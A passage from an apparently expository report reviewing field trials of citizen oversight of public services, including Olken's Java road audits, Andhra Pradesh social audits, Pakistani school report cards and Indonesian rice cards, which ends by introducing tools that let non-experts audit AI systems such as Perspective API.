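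Visibility still matters, because residents at a meeting can expose a false wage bill if somebody reads out the names and the workers are in the room, but they need an engineer to establish the thickness of a layer of rock. Similarly, people would need a statistician to find a fault in Catalonia's prison risk tool that appears only across thousands of cases. Villagers who wanted to stop the theft of materials had neither a strong personal reason to act nor the means to prove their case.

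### Who hands out the forms

Olken also randomized how the invitations and comment forms reached people. In some villages schoolchildren took them home, and in others neighborhood and hamlet heads, who had ties to the village government, handed them out.

Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points when schools distributed the forms, about as much as when an audit was certain, but it did not fall when neighborhood heads distributed them. The forms handed out by the heads also came back more favorable to the project, even though more money was missing in those villages. The heads had apparently given them to people likely to approve of the project. Development economists call this elite capture, in which local leaders turn a program meant for everyone to their own advantage.

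The estimates come from subsamples, and some are not statistically significant. The route also made no clear difference to the effect of invitations alone. But the pattern in the returned forms is hard to explain any other way. The practical lesson is that a deployer can get a reassuring answer by choosing which affected people to consult, without altering any responses.

A later re-analysis suggests that Olken's averages may understate what villagers can achieve on their own. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, found that the participation treatments substantially reduced missing spending in villages that were not certain to be audited, but that the effect disappeared in those that were. They argue that people put less effort into monitoring when they expect credible auditors. Nearly half the villages in the trial were certain to be audited, compared with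 about one in 25 in ordinary times, so the averages could hide the effect. However, the finding comes from a second look at existing data, and having officials at Uganda's clinic meetings appeared to help. Nobody has yet shown when official oversight discourages residents and when it helps them.

### Social audits in Andhra Pradesh

India's rural employment program spends money on wages and materials, the two things that mattered in Java, but on a far larger scale. It promises 100 days of paid manual work a year to any rural household that asks for it, and the workers build things like roads and ponds. The law requires "social audits", in which the people the program is meant to serve examine its spending. Most states did little about this, but the southern state of Andhra Pradesh built a system for it. *State led Social Audits* (Pande 2022) describes the semi-autonomous agency that the state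 created to run the audits, with help from civil society. *Spectators or Participants* (Aiyar and Kapoor Mehta 2019) reports six rounds of audits since 2006, in more than 21,000 village councils.

*Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery* (Afridi and Iversen, 2014) explains how an audit works. State and district auditors first demand the program's records from the subdistrict office under India's right-to-information law. They then recruit local people who have worked on the program and train them for two days. For about a week, these teams go door to door with the payroll, asking each person listed whether she did the work and received the money. They also inspect building sites, where technical members of the team check materials. All the officials responsible must then attend a public hearing. The auditors read out the complaints, witnesses confirm or correct them, and the accused can reply.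 The presiding officer records who was to blame for each confirmed irregularity. The audits cost 1 percent of the program's spending or less.

This design removes an obstacle that Javanese workers faced, since a woman who hears her own payroll entry can tell immediately if it is false. It also relies less on local leaders, because outsiders bring the records and run the process.

To test whether the audits reduced fraud, Afridi and Iversen collected 711 audit reports from 300 village councils, covering up to three rounds between 2006 and 2010. The state had not chosen at random where to start, so they compared later audits with earlier ones in the same subdistricts, allowing for trends over time. If the audits deterred theft, the number of irregularities should have fallen from one round to the next.

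The average audit confirmed 5.1 complaints in the first round and 6.3 in the third. Most were about wages, and the number of wage complaints did not change significantly after adjustment. Complaints about materials were less common but rose from 0.4 to 1.1 per audit, and each involved, on average, almost three times as much money as a wage complaint. The only encouraging result was a marginally significant fall in the sum involved in each wage complaint between the second and third rounds.

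### Did fraud move to where it was harder to see?

Afridi and Iversen think that dishonest officials learned what the auditors looked for and began stealing in other ways, much as village officials in Java may have turned to hiring relatives. A villager can easily spot unpaid wages or a pond that doesn't exist. Bribes paid on materials and missing purchase records are harder to detect, and complaints about both increased between the second and third rounds.

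The account is plausible, but the data do not establish it. In a comment published with the article, the economist Dilip Mookherjee points out that a better audit catches a larger share of the fraud, which raises the number of complaints, but also discourages fraud, which lowers it. The number of complaints alone cannot show how large each effect is. He also thinks the shift itself is unclear. Complaints about late or unpaid wages, which are easy to detect, had increased more than any other kind by the second round, and he would class missing records as easy to detect too.

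There is also evidence that villagers got better at finding fraud. In the first round, the audit teams filed 80 percent of the complaints about materials. Program workers filed a larger share later, and by the third round most of their complaints about materials concerned the harder kinds. Afridi and Iversen tried to rule out this explanation by looking only at complaints from the audit teams, and still found more missing records. But the teams had also had three rounds to learn. A researcher would need an independent measure of theft, like Olken's holes in the road, to know whether fraud had moved or auditors had learned where to look. In either case, the workers' progress shows that people with little schooling can learn to check more than their own pay.

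The clearest failure was in following up what the hearings found. By 2013 the audits in eight districts had recorded about 107,000 irregularities involving 722 million rupees. The state had recovered about 13 percent of that money, ranging from 3 percent in one district to 35 percent in another. Fewer than 1 percent of the irregularities had led to a dismissal or criminal action, and about 15 percent had led to a minor penalty, such as a fine or a reprimand. These totals include the first years of a unit the state set up in 2010 to follow up the findings.

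Weak punishment may also explain why the results differed for wages and materials. The hearings blamed most wage irregularities on the field assistant, a contract worker who usually lives in the village and has to face his neighbors afterward. The more senior officials who are likely behind thefts of materials live elsewhere, and public shame affects them less.

Afridi and Iversen recommend ending each audit with a binding agreement on who will do what by when, and punishing those at fault promptly. They cite the contract from Uganda's 2005 trial as a model. But ACT Health's villagers signed a similar contract and little came of it, so punishment is probably the more important part of the proposal, and only the state can impose it. Development Pathways' *Social Accountability in the Delivery of Social Protection India Case Study* concludes that where local elites are strong, social audits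 most likely need the state to lead them. The state did lead in Andhra Pradesh. It opened its records, trained villagers and made officials face them in public, but mostly let those officials keep the money.

### An app for watching schools being built

In Brazil, the nonprofit Transparência Brasil tried a cheaper way to involve citizens. Towns there often take years to finish schools and nurseries that the federal government has paid for. The group's phone app, Tá de Pé, listed nearby building sites and let anyone send in photographs and information anonymously. Citizens needed no training to collect this evidence. Trained staff and outside specialists judged whether the photographs showed a delay or an abandoned site, and if they did, the group took the matter up with the authorities.

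Freire, Galdino and Mignozzetti tested the app in an experiment published in 2020 and found that it did not improve the delivery of schools and nurseries. Transparência Brasil, however, reports that works monitored by citizens were 7 percent more likely to be completed. The experiment is the better guide, because the 7 percent figure may compare sites people chose to photograph with sites they ignored. If so, the difference could reflect where active citizens live, or which projects seemed active enough to be worth photographing.

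One problem was that few people used the app for its purpose. By July 2019 people had downloaded it 10,733 times, but it had produced only 347 alerts, although federal records listed more than 14,000 such projects. Town halls' response was also a problem. Galdino, Mondo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Civil Society Organizations Improve Public Service Delivery?* that officials can safely disregard scattered individuals, who cannot credibly threaten them with the loss of votes. An established local group can follow up repeatedly and take a complaint to auditors or the courts.

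They base this on a sister project, Obra Transparente, which worked with 21 local watchdog groups from 2017 to 2019. Federal government auditors helped train the groups. Transparência Brasil's *By strengthening social observatories, Obra Transparente has improved the quality* describes how engineers took group members to building sites with measuring equipment and showed them what to look for. Lawyers and engineers checked suspected violations before the groups accused anyone. The groups then went directly to the town hall, and turned to auditors and prosecutors only as a last resort.

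Galdino and colleagues estimate that the monitoring raised the share of completed projects by about 8 percentage points. The towns were not randomly assigned, so the researchers compared the change in monitored towns with the change elsewhere in the same five states, a method called difference-in-differences. It assumes that the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the monitoring. The gap had been fairly steady beforehand, but the monitored towns started far behind, with 35 percent of their projects completed when monitoring began in September 2018, compared with 59 percent elsewhere. By October 2023, the figures were 79 and 87 percent.

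Towns that are far behind have more left to finish, so some catching up is likely anyway. Over those five years, both groups completed about 67 percent of their outstanding projects. In the three years before monitoring, the project towns had been slower, finishing 21 percent of their outstanding work while the others finished 26 percent. The watchdogs may well have helped, but most of the gap closed after the project had ended, and one of the four researchers works for the organization that ran it. Organized groups supported by engineers are more promising than an app for individuals, but the evidence for them is still much weaker than the evidence for Indonesia's auditors.

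## School report cards and ration cards: information people could use

A villager who learns that a road is short of gravel can do little about it alone. But a parent who learns that another school in the village teaches better may be able to move her child there, and a woman who learns that the government has promised her 15 kilograms of cheap rice a month can ask for it. In five countries, researchers have tested giving people information about the quality of a service or their right to it. The ways people could use that information differed greatly.

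Economists call leaving one provider for another "exit". It works on providers that lose money when people leave. A person makes an individual claim when she demands something the rules already promise her, and she keeps whatever she wins. People apply collective pressure when they push together for a better service that everyone will share, so some may free-ride on the others' effort.

| Place | What people received | What they could do with it |
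|---|---|---|
| Punjab, Pakistan | Test scores for their child and for every school in the village | Exit, or pressure on the current school |
| Uttar Pradesh, India | Information about school committees and children's learning | Collective pressure; in some villages, teaching children themselves |
| Uganda | A scorecard for the school's committee | Collective pressure |
| Indonesia | A card stating their right to subsidized rice | An individual claim, which publicity made safer in some villages |
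| Kenya | Their own child's test results, with advice | Collective pressure, or more help at home |

### Schools that parents could leave

*Report Cards* (Andrabi, Das and Khwaja, 2017) studied 112 villages in the Pakistani province of Punjab. Each had at least one private school, and the average village had about seven schools, public and private. Children rarely went to school outside their village, so each village was its own small market. Public schools were free, and private schools set their own fees, which were about $20 a year.

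The researchers tested about 12,000 third-graders in English, Urdu and mathematics. In half the villages, chosen at random, they then gave parents and schools a two-page report card. One page had the child's scores, and the other had the average score and rank of every school in the village. The researchers handed out the cards at meetings, where they explained the numbers but did not propose any action. They also announced that they would retest the children in a year.

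By then, test scores in the villages with report cards were 0.11 standard deviations higher than in the others, private school fees were 17 percent lower, and primary enrollment was 4.5 percent higher. The gain in scores equaled 42 percent of what a child in the study normally gained in a year. Testing the children and distributing the cards cost about $1 per child.

Few parents moved their children, and the share who did was about the same with and without report cards. Children who stayed at the same school gained as much as the rest, so the possibility that parents might leave seems to have been enough to make schools improve. Scores at the weaker private schools rose by 0.31 SD, and these schools appear to have shortened breaks to make more time for teaching. They were also 12.5 percentage points more likely to close than similar schools elsewhere, or about six extra closures.

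The better private schools did not improve, but they cut their fees the most. This is odd at first sight, since parents now had proof that these schools were good. Andrabi and colleagues explain it with a standard model of markets in which buyers cannot fully judge quality. Suppose a good school spends c₁ on each pupil, a bad school spends c₀, and the good school charges a fee p. If the good school secretly lowered its quality, a share D of parents would notice and leave. The school would lose its profit, p − c₁, on each of those parents, and save c₁ − c₀ on each of the others. Parents can take a high fee as a sign of quality only if this kind of cheating does not pay:

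D × (p − c₁) ≥ (1 − D) × (c₁ − c₀)

In an invented example, a good school spends 1,000 rupees per pupil and a bad one spends 800. If half the parents would notice a drop in quality, the good school has to charge at least 1,200 rupees for its fee to be a believable sign of quality. If 80 percent would notice, 1,050 is enough. Report cards make parents more likely to notice, so good schools need a smaller markup.

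Public schools improved too, by 0.09 SD, though this falls just short of statistical significance. They charge no fees and seldom close, so they had little to lose if parents moved their children, and their gains were no larger where there was more competition. Parents at these schools had more contact with teachers after receiving the cards, and Andrabi and colleagues think that parents' complaints made poor teaching uncomfortable for staff. But the schools also received the cards, and teachers may have worked harder simply because they saw their results beside those of other schools, as clinic staff apparently did in ACT Health.

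The trial is good evidence that information works when people can leave, but the evidence is weaker for people who can't. Welfare recipients can't leave, so the modest result for public schools is more relevant to them.

### Committees that parents did not know about

In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, the national program for primary education had set up committees of local leaders and parents, with powers over public schools' money and how the schools were run. But before their trial began, Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues found that people did not know the committees existed (*Pitfalls of Participatory Programs*, 2010).

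The researchers tried three programs. They held meetings to inform villagers about the committees, trained residents to test children's learning, and trained volunteers to teach children to read. Information about the committees and children's poor learning did not get parents more involved with the public schools, and the schools did not change. But young people in the villages volunteered to teach reading, and the children who attended their classes became substantially better readers.

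Villagers therefore cared enough about education to give up their time for it. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that even people who are willing to make an effort face substantial obstacles to improving public schools. A volunteer needs only some children to teach a class, and can see whether they are learning. Pressing a school through a committee requires other parents to join in, the committee to act, and the teachers to take notice, and a parent may reasonably expect one of those steps to fail.

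Andrabi and colleagues point to another difference from Pakistan. Parents in Uttar Pradesh learned how children in the village were doing overall, but not how each school performed, so they could not compare schools. Parents in Punjab could compare schools and also had other schools to choose from. The two trials can't show whether the comparison or the choice mattered more.

The reading classes also have no obvious counterpart for most AI systems. Residents can teach children to read when the school hasn't, but they can't run a fairer fraud model alongside the city's.

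### Who chooses the measures

Ugandan primary schools have management committees too. Teachers at these schools are often absent and seldom punished for it, according to *Community Involvement Improves Performance in Ugandan Primary Schools* (Guloba, Kasirye and colleagues, 2012). In a randomized trial, the economists Abigail Barr, Frederick Mugisha, Pieter Serneels and Andrew Zeitlin gave school committees a scorecard to track their own school. Some committees used a standard scorecard, while others first had to agree on what theirs would measure.

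Schools did better when the committee chose the measures. A University of Bristol article, based on a briefing about the research, recommends that governments let communities choose their school's priorities by consensus.

One possible explanation is that local people choose more useful measures because they know best what is wrong with their school. Barr and her coauthors favor another explanation, which Lieberman, Posner and Tsai summarize in *Does Information Lead to More Active Citizenship?* (2014). Information had a stronger effect when committee members also discussed it with one another, and the discussion may have helped them act together. A parent who has just heard the rest of the committee agree that absent teachers are the main problem can be more confident of support when she raises it with the head teacher than a parent who has received a form from outside.

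If this explanation is right, the benefit comes from reaching agreement, and the measures matter less. The two are hard to separate, because a committee cannot choose measures by consensus without discussing them. Choosing the measures is not essential, since the 2005 trial in Uganda's clinics had good results with measures that researchers had picked. Staff could also steer a committee towards measures that make the school look good, much as neighborhood heads in Java apparently steered the comment forms.

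The broader record is disappointing, despite one encouraging trial. Kabay (2020) cites a review of "school-based management" in poorer countries, a broad range of programs that give schools and their communities more control. Of the review's 19 estimates of the effect on learning, five were positive and statistically significant, one was negative and significant, and 13 showed no clear effect.

The choice of measures also determines which faults an audit can reveal. This was one reason drivers who investigated Uber's pay algorithm chose what to measure.

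### Fifteen kilograms of rice

Abhijit Banerjee, who had worked on the trial in Uttar Pradesh, later studied a program in Indonesia where people could ask for something much more specific. The program, Raskin, entitled 17.5 million poor households to buy 15 kilograms of rice a month at about a fifth of the market price. *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) found that eligible households actually bought about 5 kilograms and paid over 40 percent more than the official price. They received only about a third of the subsidy the government intended.

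Village officials distributed the rice with little supervision. They sold some of it to households that did not qualify, and some disappeared. They also had honest reasons to depart from the rules, because the government did not pay for transport within the district and its list of eligible households missed some poor families. Villagers couldn't tell how much of the shortfall these reasons explained, and only 30 percent of eligible households knew they were on the list.

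The government mailed cards to eligible households in 378 of the study's 572 villages, chosen at random. Each card listed the household's members and stated that the household could buy 15 kilograms of rice a month. Eligible households in these villages received 26 percent more subsidy than those in the other villages, mostly because they got more rice. Ineligible households received no less in total, so the extra rice must have come from rice that previously went missing. The researchers estimate that losses fell by between 33 and 58 percent, though both figures are imprecise.

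The cards had this effect even though many never arrived. Eligible households in the card villages were only 30 percentage points more likely to have a card. The post office often relied on village leaders to find people's homes, and visiting staff sometimes found the cards still in a drawer in the village head's office.

The government also printed the official price on half of the cards. Households in villages that received these cards gained about twice as much as households whose cards had no price, although the difference is only marginally significant. Their gain came almost entirely from more rice, as the price they paid barely fell. Banerjee and colleagues take this as a sign of bargaining, because officials could satisfy an insistent customer with more rice, whereas fear of an inspection would have led them to charge the correct price. The effect was still there 18 months later,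 although the central government had not increased its monitoring.

In another variation, the government sent cards only to the poorest third or so of eligible households in some villages. Those households gained as much as they would have if everyone had received a card. The other eligible households had the same right to the rice and were on the same list held by the village head, but the researchers detected no gain for them. This is what one would expect from individual claims, since each household won rice only for itself.

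### When people know that others know

The government also tested whether publicizing the information helped. In about half of the card villages, a facilitator put up posters in every hamlet listing the eligible households and announcing the cards, and a recorded message played over the mosque's loudspeaker. Eligible households in these villages gained 9,666 rupiah a month, compared with 4,839 where the government had only mailed the cards. At the time, 10,000 rupiah was about a dollar.

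More people got their cards, perhaps because officials found it harder to withhold them once everyone had heard about them. That explains part of the difference, but publicity increased card receipt by only 6 percentage points, too little to account for a doubling. The estimated gain per card was also larger with publicity, at 31,160 rupiah against 18,833 without it, though chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twelve.

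Banerjee and colleagues suggest that publicity made it safer to complain. A village head can retaliate against one household much more easily than against fifty, so each household would rather complain together with others. But the others will join only if they know their rights too and expect others to join as well. A woman who gets a card in the mail learns what she is owed, but not whether her neighbors know their rights too. When she hears an announcement over the loudspeaker, she knows that they heard it as well and that they know she did, which game theorists call common knowledge.

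To check whether beliefs had changed in this way, the researchers asked villagers how many eligible households had seen the list, and scored the answers from 0 for none to 3 for most. The average was 0.31 in villages without cards, 0.08 higher where the government had mailed cards, and 0.36 higher where it had also publicized them. Villagers were no better at saying which of their neighbors were on the list, so they had learned that other people were informed but not exactly who was entitled to rice.

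This supports the explanation but does not prove it. Even with the posters, only about one in five eligible households said they had seen the list. More people also learned about their own eligibility from the publicity, and village officials may have behaved better after seeing the posted list. The trial did not separate these effects from the effect of what people believed about one another.

There are other signs that people acted together. Leaders reported protests in about 18 percent of card villages, compared with 11 percent of the others. After the government had extended the cards nationwide, a village head in another part of the country told the researchers about his yearly meeting, where he would propose a way to share the rice among eligible and ineligible households and ask residents to agree. Once they had cards, the eligible households refused, and from then on he had to give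 them the full 15 kilograms. Each family wanted its own rice, but they could insist on it because they refused together.

The people a fraud model flags would find this harder, because none of them knows who else has received a letter.

### From information to action

A study in Kenya gives the most detailed account of why information often has no effect. Uwezo, an education initiative in East Africa, sent volunteers to homes in randomly selected villages to test children aged 6 to 16 in reading and arithmetic. The volunteers gave parents the results on the spot, along with a poster of ways to improve their children's learning and a leaflet on how to join local and national efforts.

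About three months later, Lieberman and colleagues surveyed 550 households in 13 of these villages and 13 similar ones that Uwezo had not visited. They compared 14 outcomes, including whether parents had met teachers, joined education groups or read to their children, and found no effect on any.

To find out why, the researchers listed what has to be true before information can lead a parent to act, then checked their surveys and fieldwork for each condition.

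| The parent must... | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| understand the information | Most parents seemed to |
| learn something new | Of those who remembered the results, 60 percent had expected them |
| care about this problem more than others | Parents dividing 1,000 shillings between a school, a clinic and a well gave the school 380 on average |
| feel responsible for acting | 6 percent said that parents were most responsible for making sure teachers teach; 83 percent named the school or its head |
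| know what to do | 72 percent did not |
| have the skills to do it | 17 percent had ever contacted an official |
| expect officials to respond fairly | 67 percent thought that complaining about corruption at a school or clinic would probably bring punishment |
| expect others to join in | Parents in more trusting, cooperative villages responded no more than others |

Parents must also have something left to do that they are not already doing.

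Uwezo's test was also too easy for older children. The volunteers gave every child questions meant for the second year of school, when children are normally six or seven. More than half passed everything, including more than three quarters of those over 12. Many of these older children were probably behind for their age, so the good news their parents received was false. An easy test can reassure people about a failing service, which is another reason to care who chooses the measure.

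However, no single missing condition explains the result. The researchers found no effect among parents of children under ten, even though most of those children had failed, or among parents who knew what action to take. Free-riding is not a sufficient explanation either, because parents did no more to help their own children at home, where they could not leave the work to others. Several conditions may have to hold at once, but the sample was too small to test combinations.

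The study was also too small to detect modest effects. With 146 households that had received the results, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 SD or more, roughly one extra action out of nine to help the child's school. It would probably have missed the 0.14 SD increase in contact between parents and public schools in Pakistan. Uwezo had also reached only about a dozen households in each village, a small group to start a campaign. The finding is evidence against the idea that test results and a leaflet will transform how parents behave, but they could still have a small effect, or a larger one where most of the village takes part.

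The list still helps explain why the Indonesian cards worked. Most eligible households had not known they qualified, so the information was new. Rice mattered to them, and nobody else was going to claim their share for them. They already knew where to go each month and whom to ask, and the posters gave them some reason to expect their neighbors would be asking too. The Kenyan parents had a test result but no rule stating what a school owed their child, and most thought the school was someone else's responsibility.

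## When citizen oversight works: what the trials show together

Development agencies spent heavily on citizen oversight before most of these trials had results. Raffler and colleagues cite an estimate that the World Bank put $85 billion into programs based on it in the early 2000s. The trials' results conflicted. Ration cards got Indonesian households more rice, but test results made no detectable difference to what Kenyan parents did. Reviewers can pool such results by converting them to standard deviations and averaging them, with more weight on the more precise estimates. The average shows what a typical program achieves but not why results differ between programs.

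### Thirty-five programs, pooled

*Does incorporating participation and accountability improve development outcomes?* (Waddington, Sonnenfeld and colleagues, 2019) reviews evaluations of 35 programs in low- and middle-income countries, selected from more than 10,000 papers. The programs ranged from clinic report cards to village budgeting and residents' committees that manage forests. The table gives some of the pooled effects. Where the 95 percent interval includes zero, chance could account for the result.

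| Outcome | Pooled effect (SD) | 95% interval | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at meetings | 0.69 | 0.22 to 1.15 | 5 |
| Active participation, such as speaking at meetings | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.33 | 9 |
| Actions by providers | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 | 12 |
| Public spending | −0.02 | −0.08 to 0.05 | 6 |
| Quality of service | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.18 | 16 |
| Staff attendance | 0.02 | −0.19 to 0.24 | 4 |

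The programs were good at getting people to meetings and fairly good at getting them to take part, but they had no reliable effect on what providers did. The two largest estimates for provider actions came from Uganda's 2005 clinic trial and Indonesia's ration card trial, so the best-known successes are not typical.

The figure for quality of service depends heavily on the weaker studies. Six non-randomized evaluations averaged 0.29 SD, while ten randomized estimates averaged 0.05 SD. An effect of 0.05 SD would lift a service from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and it could be due to chance. Communities that volunteer for a program are often better organized already, which would inflate the non-randomized results.

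Waddington and colleagues think the success of citizen oversight depends largely on whether users meet the people who serve them. Programs aimed at health workers sometimes changed what staff did. Programs aimed at services like roads, whose users never meet the builders, seem to need the backing of a respected local organization. Publishing information about politicians' performance rarely improved services, partly because politicians can plausibly say they don't control them.

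### Forests and water in six countries

Results are harder to pool when every program is different, so researchers in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda ran similar trials of community monitoring, in which people keep watch over a shared forest or water supply near where they live. In *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) combine the results from 400 communities randomly assigned to monitoring and 347 that were not.

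In most of the countries, the program began with a community workshop. In all of them, local monitors trained and paid by the organizers reported on the resource for at least a year, and the organizers shared the findings with residents through meetings, fliers or posters. The researchers measured the results physically, through forest loss, pollutants in water and the electricity that wells used.

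Monitoring reduced use of the resource and made residents more satisfied with it and better informed about it. Slough and colleagues call all these effects modest. Bhumi Purohit, in a brief with the same title, adds that the effects were largest where overuse was worst, which resembles the pattern for child deaths in Uganda's clinics. Residents' willingness to protect the resource rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

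This is the best evidence that outsiders can start community monitoring and that it can then do some good. But in Liberia and Uganda the residents were themselves cutting down too many trees, so they could fix the problem by cutting fewer, without having to persuade a ministry. If a welfare model wrongly flags someone, she can't fix the model by changing her own behavior.

### Forums run by the government

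Uganda's government has tried citizen oversight on a national scale. In 2009 the Office of the Prime Minister began holding public forums, called barazas, where officials report on how they have used public money and citizens can challenge them. Mogues, Van Campenhout and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of community-based monitoring on public service delivery*, tested barazas in a randomized trial. They assigned some sub-counties to get a full baraza, some a version with information but little discussion, some a version with discussion but no opening report, and some none. Another group got barazas for a whole district.

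The trial found no significant effect on public services overall. Farming services improved, but *Community advocacy forums and public service delivery in Uganda* (Van Campenhout, Kabunga and colleagues, 2021), a fuller account of the same trial, shows that this result passes only a looser test of significance than the usual one. The clearest change was in visits to farmers by agricultural experts. About 18 percent of households had received a visit in the past year, and full sub-county barazas raised the share by 5.6 percentage points, mostly among people living near the sub-county headquarters. The researchers examined 12 other farming outcomes and many more in health, schooling and water, so a few such results could arise by chance.

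The government also held only 67 of the 155 planned sub-county barazas, and it may have started with places that were easier to reach or politically favored. The researchers therefore chose comparison areas that resembled the treated ones in location, roads, political connections and other respects. This adjustment is reasonable, but the comparison no longer relies on random assignment alone.

Van Campenhout and colleagues still recommend barazas. They argue that each forum took up different local problems, so an average over all services in all places would hide a repaired well in one sub-county and a better school in another. This could be true, but the same argument could be used to explain away almost any disappointing result. To test it, someone would have to record what people complained about at each forum and check whether those things improved.

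### Voice and teeth

Jonathan Fox of American University thinks researchers have mostly tested the wrong programs. Fox (2015), in *Social Accountability*, divides citizen oversight into "tactical" and "strategic" approaches. A tactical program is a single, limited intervention aimed only at citizens. It gives them information on the assumption that they will then organize and the state will respond. A strategic program combines several methods, makes it easier and safer for people to act together, and strengthens the government's ability to respond. Fox calls the pairing of pressure from below with reform from above a "sandwich strategy", which joins citizens' "voice" to the state's "teeth". In Fox's reading of the evidence, strategic programs do much better than tactical ones, which have mixed results.

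Fox also has an explanation for why local programs disappoint. In a 2014 working paper, also called *Social accountability*, he objects that development agencies treat government failure as a problem at the "end of the pipe". If drugs go missing in the capital, residents who monitor the village clinic can't see where the loss happens, and they need allies who can trace the supply back to the capital.

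The argument's weakness is that the two kinds of program have been tested differently. Field experiments, as Fox says, study tactical programs, because a researcher can randomly choose which villages get a report card but not which governments want reform. The evidence for strategic programs therefore comes mostly from non-randomized cases, and people tend to write up the reforms that went well. The gap between randomized and non-randomized results in the 3ie review shows how much study design can affect results.

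Fox's theory also risks being circular. Andhra Pradesh's social audits combined citizens' testimony with state power about as fully as any program described so far, yet the state recovered only 13 percent of the missing money. A supporter of Fox can answer that the audits lacked teeth, and that is probably right. But if every failure is taken to show a lack of teeth, no case could count against the theory.

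Olken's Java study comes close to a randomized test because he assigned audits and invitations independently. The audits cut missing spending, which supports the case for official enforcement. In the later re-analysis, however, invitations helped only where an audit was not certain, so enforcement seems to have replaced citizens' efforts instead of strengthening them. Fox argues persuasively that information alone is seldom enough. It remains a reasonable hypothesis that citizen voice and official enforcement achieve more together than separately.

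### Five conditions

The trial results suggest five conditions under which citizen oversight is likely to get a fault fixed, but no trial tested all five. Looking for a pattern after seeing which programs succeeded can also turn up one that isn't there. In the 3ie review, the ten randomized estimates of service quality varied no more than chance would produce, so there is little difference in that outcome to explain. The randomized estimates of access to services varied more than chance would produce.

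| Condition | What it requires | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Affected people can observe the fault or have it measured for them | Randomized comparisons |
| Attribution | They can trace the fault to someone who could have acted otherwise | A comparison between separate trials |
| Organization | Enough of them can act together, and have reason to | One randomized comparison and several weaker patterns |
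| Leverage | They, or an official who listens to them, can impose a cost on whoever is responsible | Randomized for official audits, subgroup patterns for citizens' own power |
| Means to respond | Whoever is responsible has the authority and resources to fix the fault | Patterns within trials and case studies |

Two randomized trials directly support **visibility** as a condition. Schools in Punjab improved after parents could compare their results, and poor households in Indonesia got more rice after they received cards showing how much they were owed. In both cases people had lacked a particular fact, but the trials in Kenya and Uttar Pradesh show that supplying facts is not enough.

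Some faults also take skill to see. Waddington and colleagues contrast road monitors in Afghanistan, who were trained to judge whether construction was sound, with citizens in Colombia who attended public meetings about building projects without such training. The Afghan program had better results, but the two differed in many other ways. In a Ugandan trial by Nathan Fiala and Patrick Premand, training and performance scorecards did not increase the number of people who monitored local projects, but existing monitors became better at it. In communities whose projects supplied livestock, households that had both ended up with more assets.

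Economists call the patient a principal, who wants something done, and the nurse an agent, who does it. The patient sees only the result, which also depends on things the nurse doesn't control, so the patient may not know whether care was poor because the nurse shirked or because no drugs arrived.

How much should poor care make a patient suspect the nurse? Suppose that staff shirk with probability s, that supplies fail with probability q, that the two are independent, and that either one is enough to make care poor. Then:

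P(staff shirked | poor care) = s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − q))

As an invented example, suppose s is 50 percent. If supplies fail 10 percent of the time, a patient who gets poor care can be 91 percent sure that the staff shirked. If supplies fail 80 percent of the time, she can be only 56 percent sure, barely above the 50 percent she started with. Raffler and colleagues point out that supplies often fail in Uganda. Measuring the quality of care more exactly would not help a patient there, but counting how often the nurse came to work would, because it measures the nurse's effort separately from the supplies.

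The evidence that this matters in practice is suggestive. Report cards that included such a count seem to have shifted Uganda's clinic contracts toward local remedies, but that finding comes from comparing separate trials. No one has randomly varied whether residents could tell who was at fault.

The best evidence on organization again comes from Indonesia, where randomly assigned publicity roughly doubled the gain from the ration cards, though helping people act together may not have been the only way the publicity worked.

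The other evidence is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Ugandans who could text anonymous comments to their local government sent many messages, but services did not measurably improve. Waddington and colleagues suggest this was because the messages were private, so people with the same complaint never found one another. In the Brazilian part of the six-country trials, few communities kept monitoring their groundwater. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that uptake was less likely where leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate, though the researchers looked for reasons only after the program had struggled.

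An outside organization can supply some of what residents lack. In Afghanistan, a well-known charity, Integrity Watch Afghanistan, helped the road monitors get contracts and brought builders and officials to meetings with them. Some monitors had the local mullah announce their findings during sermons. The gains faded when the charity stopped taking part.

**Leverage.** Java's audits provide the strongest evidence, but mainly about the power of officials. The evidence on citizens' own power comes from subgroups. A trial of scorecards on Ugandan district politicians, cited by Raffler and colleagues, found that the politicians performed better only in constituencies where they faced real competition. People in power can also stop the monitoring. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, local police chiefs who were supposed to let community observers into their stations falsified the records or ignored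 the order.

Providers sometimes improve without any threat of punishment. Raffler and colleagues found that ACT Health's effect on the quality of care was 0.06 SD after eight months and 0.07 SD after twenty, so it did not appear to fade over that period, although they expect such improvements to fade once staff realize that nobody will punish them.

The condition with the least evidence is that providers need the means to respond to complaints. ACT Health's clearest gains were in things that staff controlled themselves, but this pattern comes from comparing parts of a single index, and most of the other parts improved too little to measure. The 3ie review concludes that citizen engagement alone may not make people healthier or richer where supplies are the bottleneck, but this is the reviewers' interpretation of many different programs. None of these trials randomly chose which providers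 got the money or authority to act on complaints.

A program in Malawi shows why satisfaction is a poor test of whether a provider has responded. Residents and health workers drew up scorecards together while a national scandal was disrupting medical supplies. Satisfaction with health services fell in the comparison communities but rose in those with scorecards. The evaluators suggest that residents who had learned about the difficulties their clinic faced came to expect less of it.

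## Whether people without technical training can find faults in AI systems

Villagers in Java needed an engineer to tell them how much rock lay under their road. Most faults in AI systems are similarly hidden, but since 2022 researchers have built tools that let ordinary people do some of the measuring themselves. These researchers' studies mainly concern visibility, the first of the five conditions.

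### Extending one person's judgment

Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes IndieLabel, an early tool built by the computer scientist Michelle Lam and her colleagues. It lets users audit Perspective API, software that publishers such as *The New York Times* use to score how "toxic" a text is. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model on those ratings to predict how the user would rate a much larger collection. The user then picks a topic, and a chart shows where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted ratings. The user can send the developer a report with examples and reasons.

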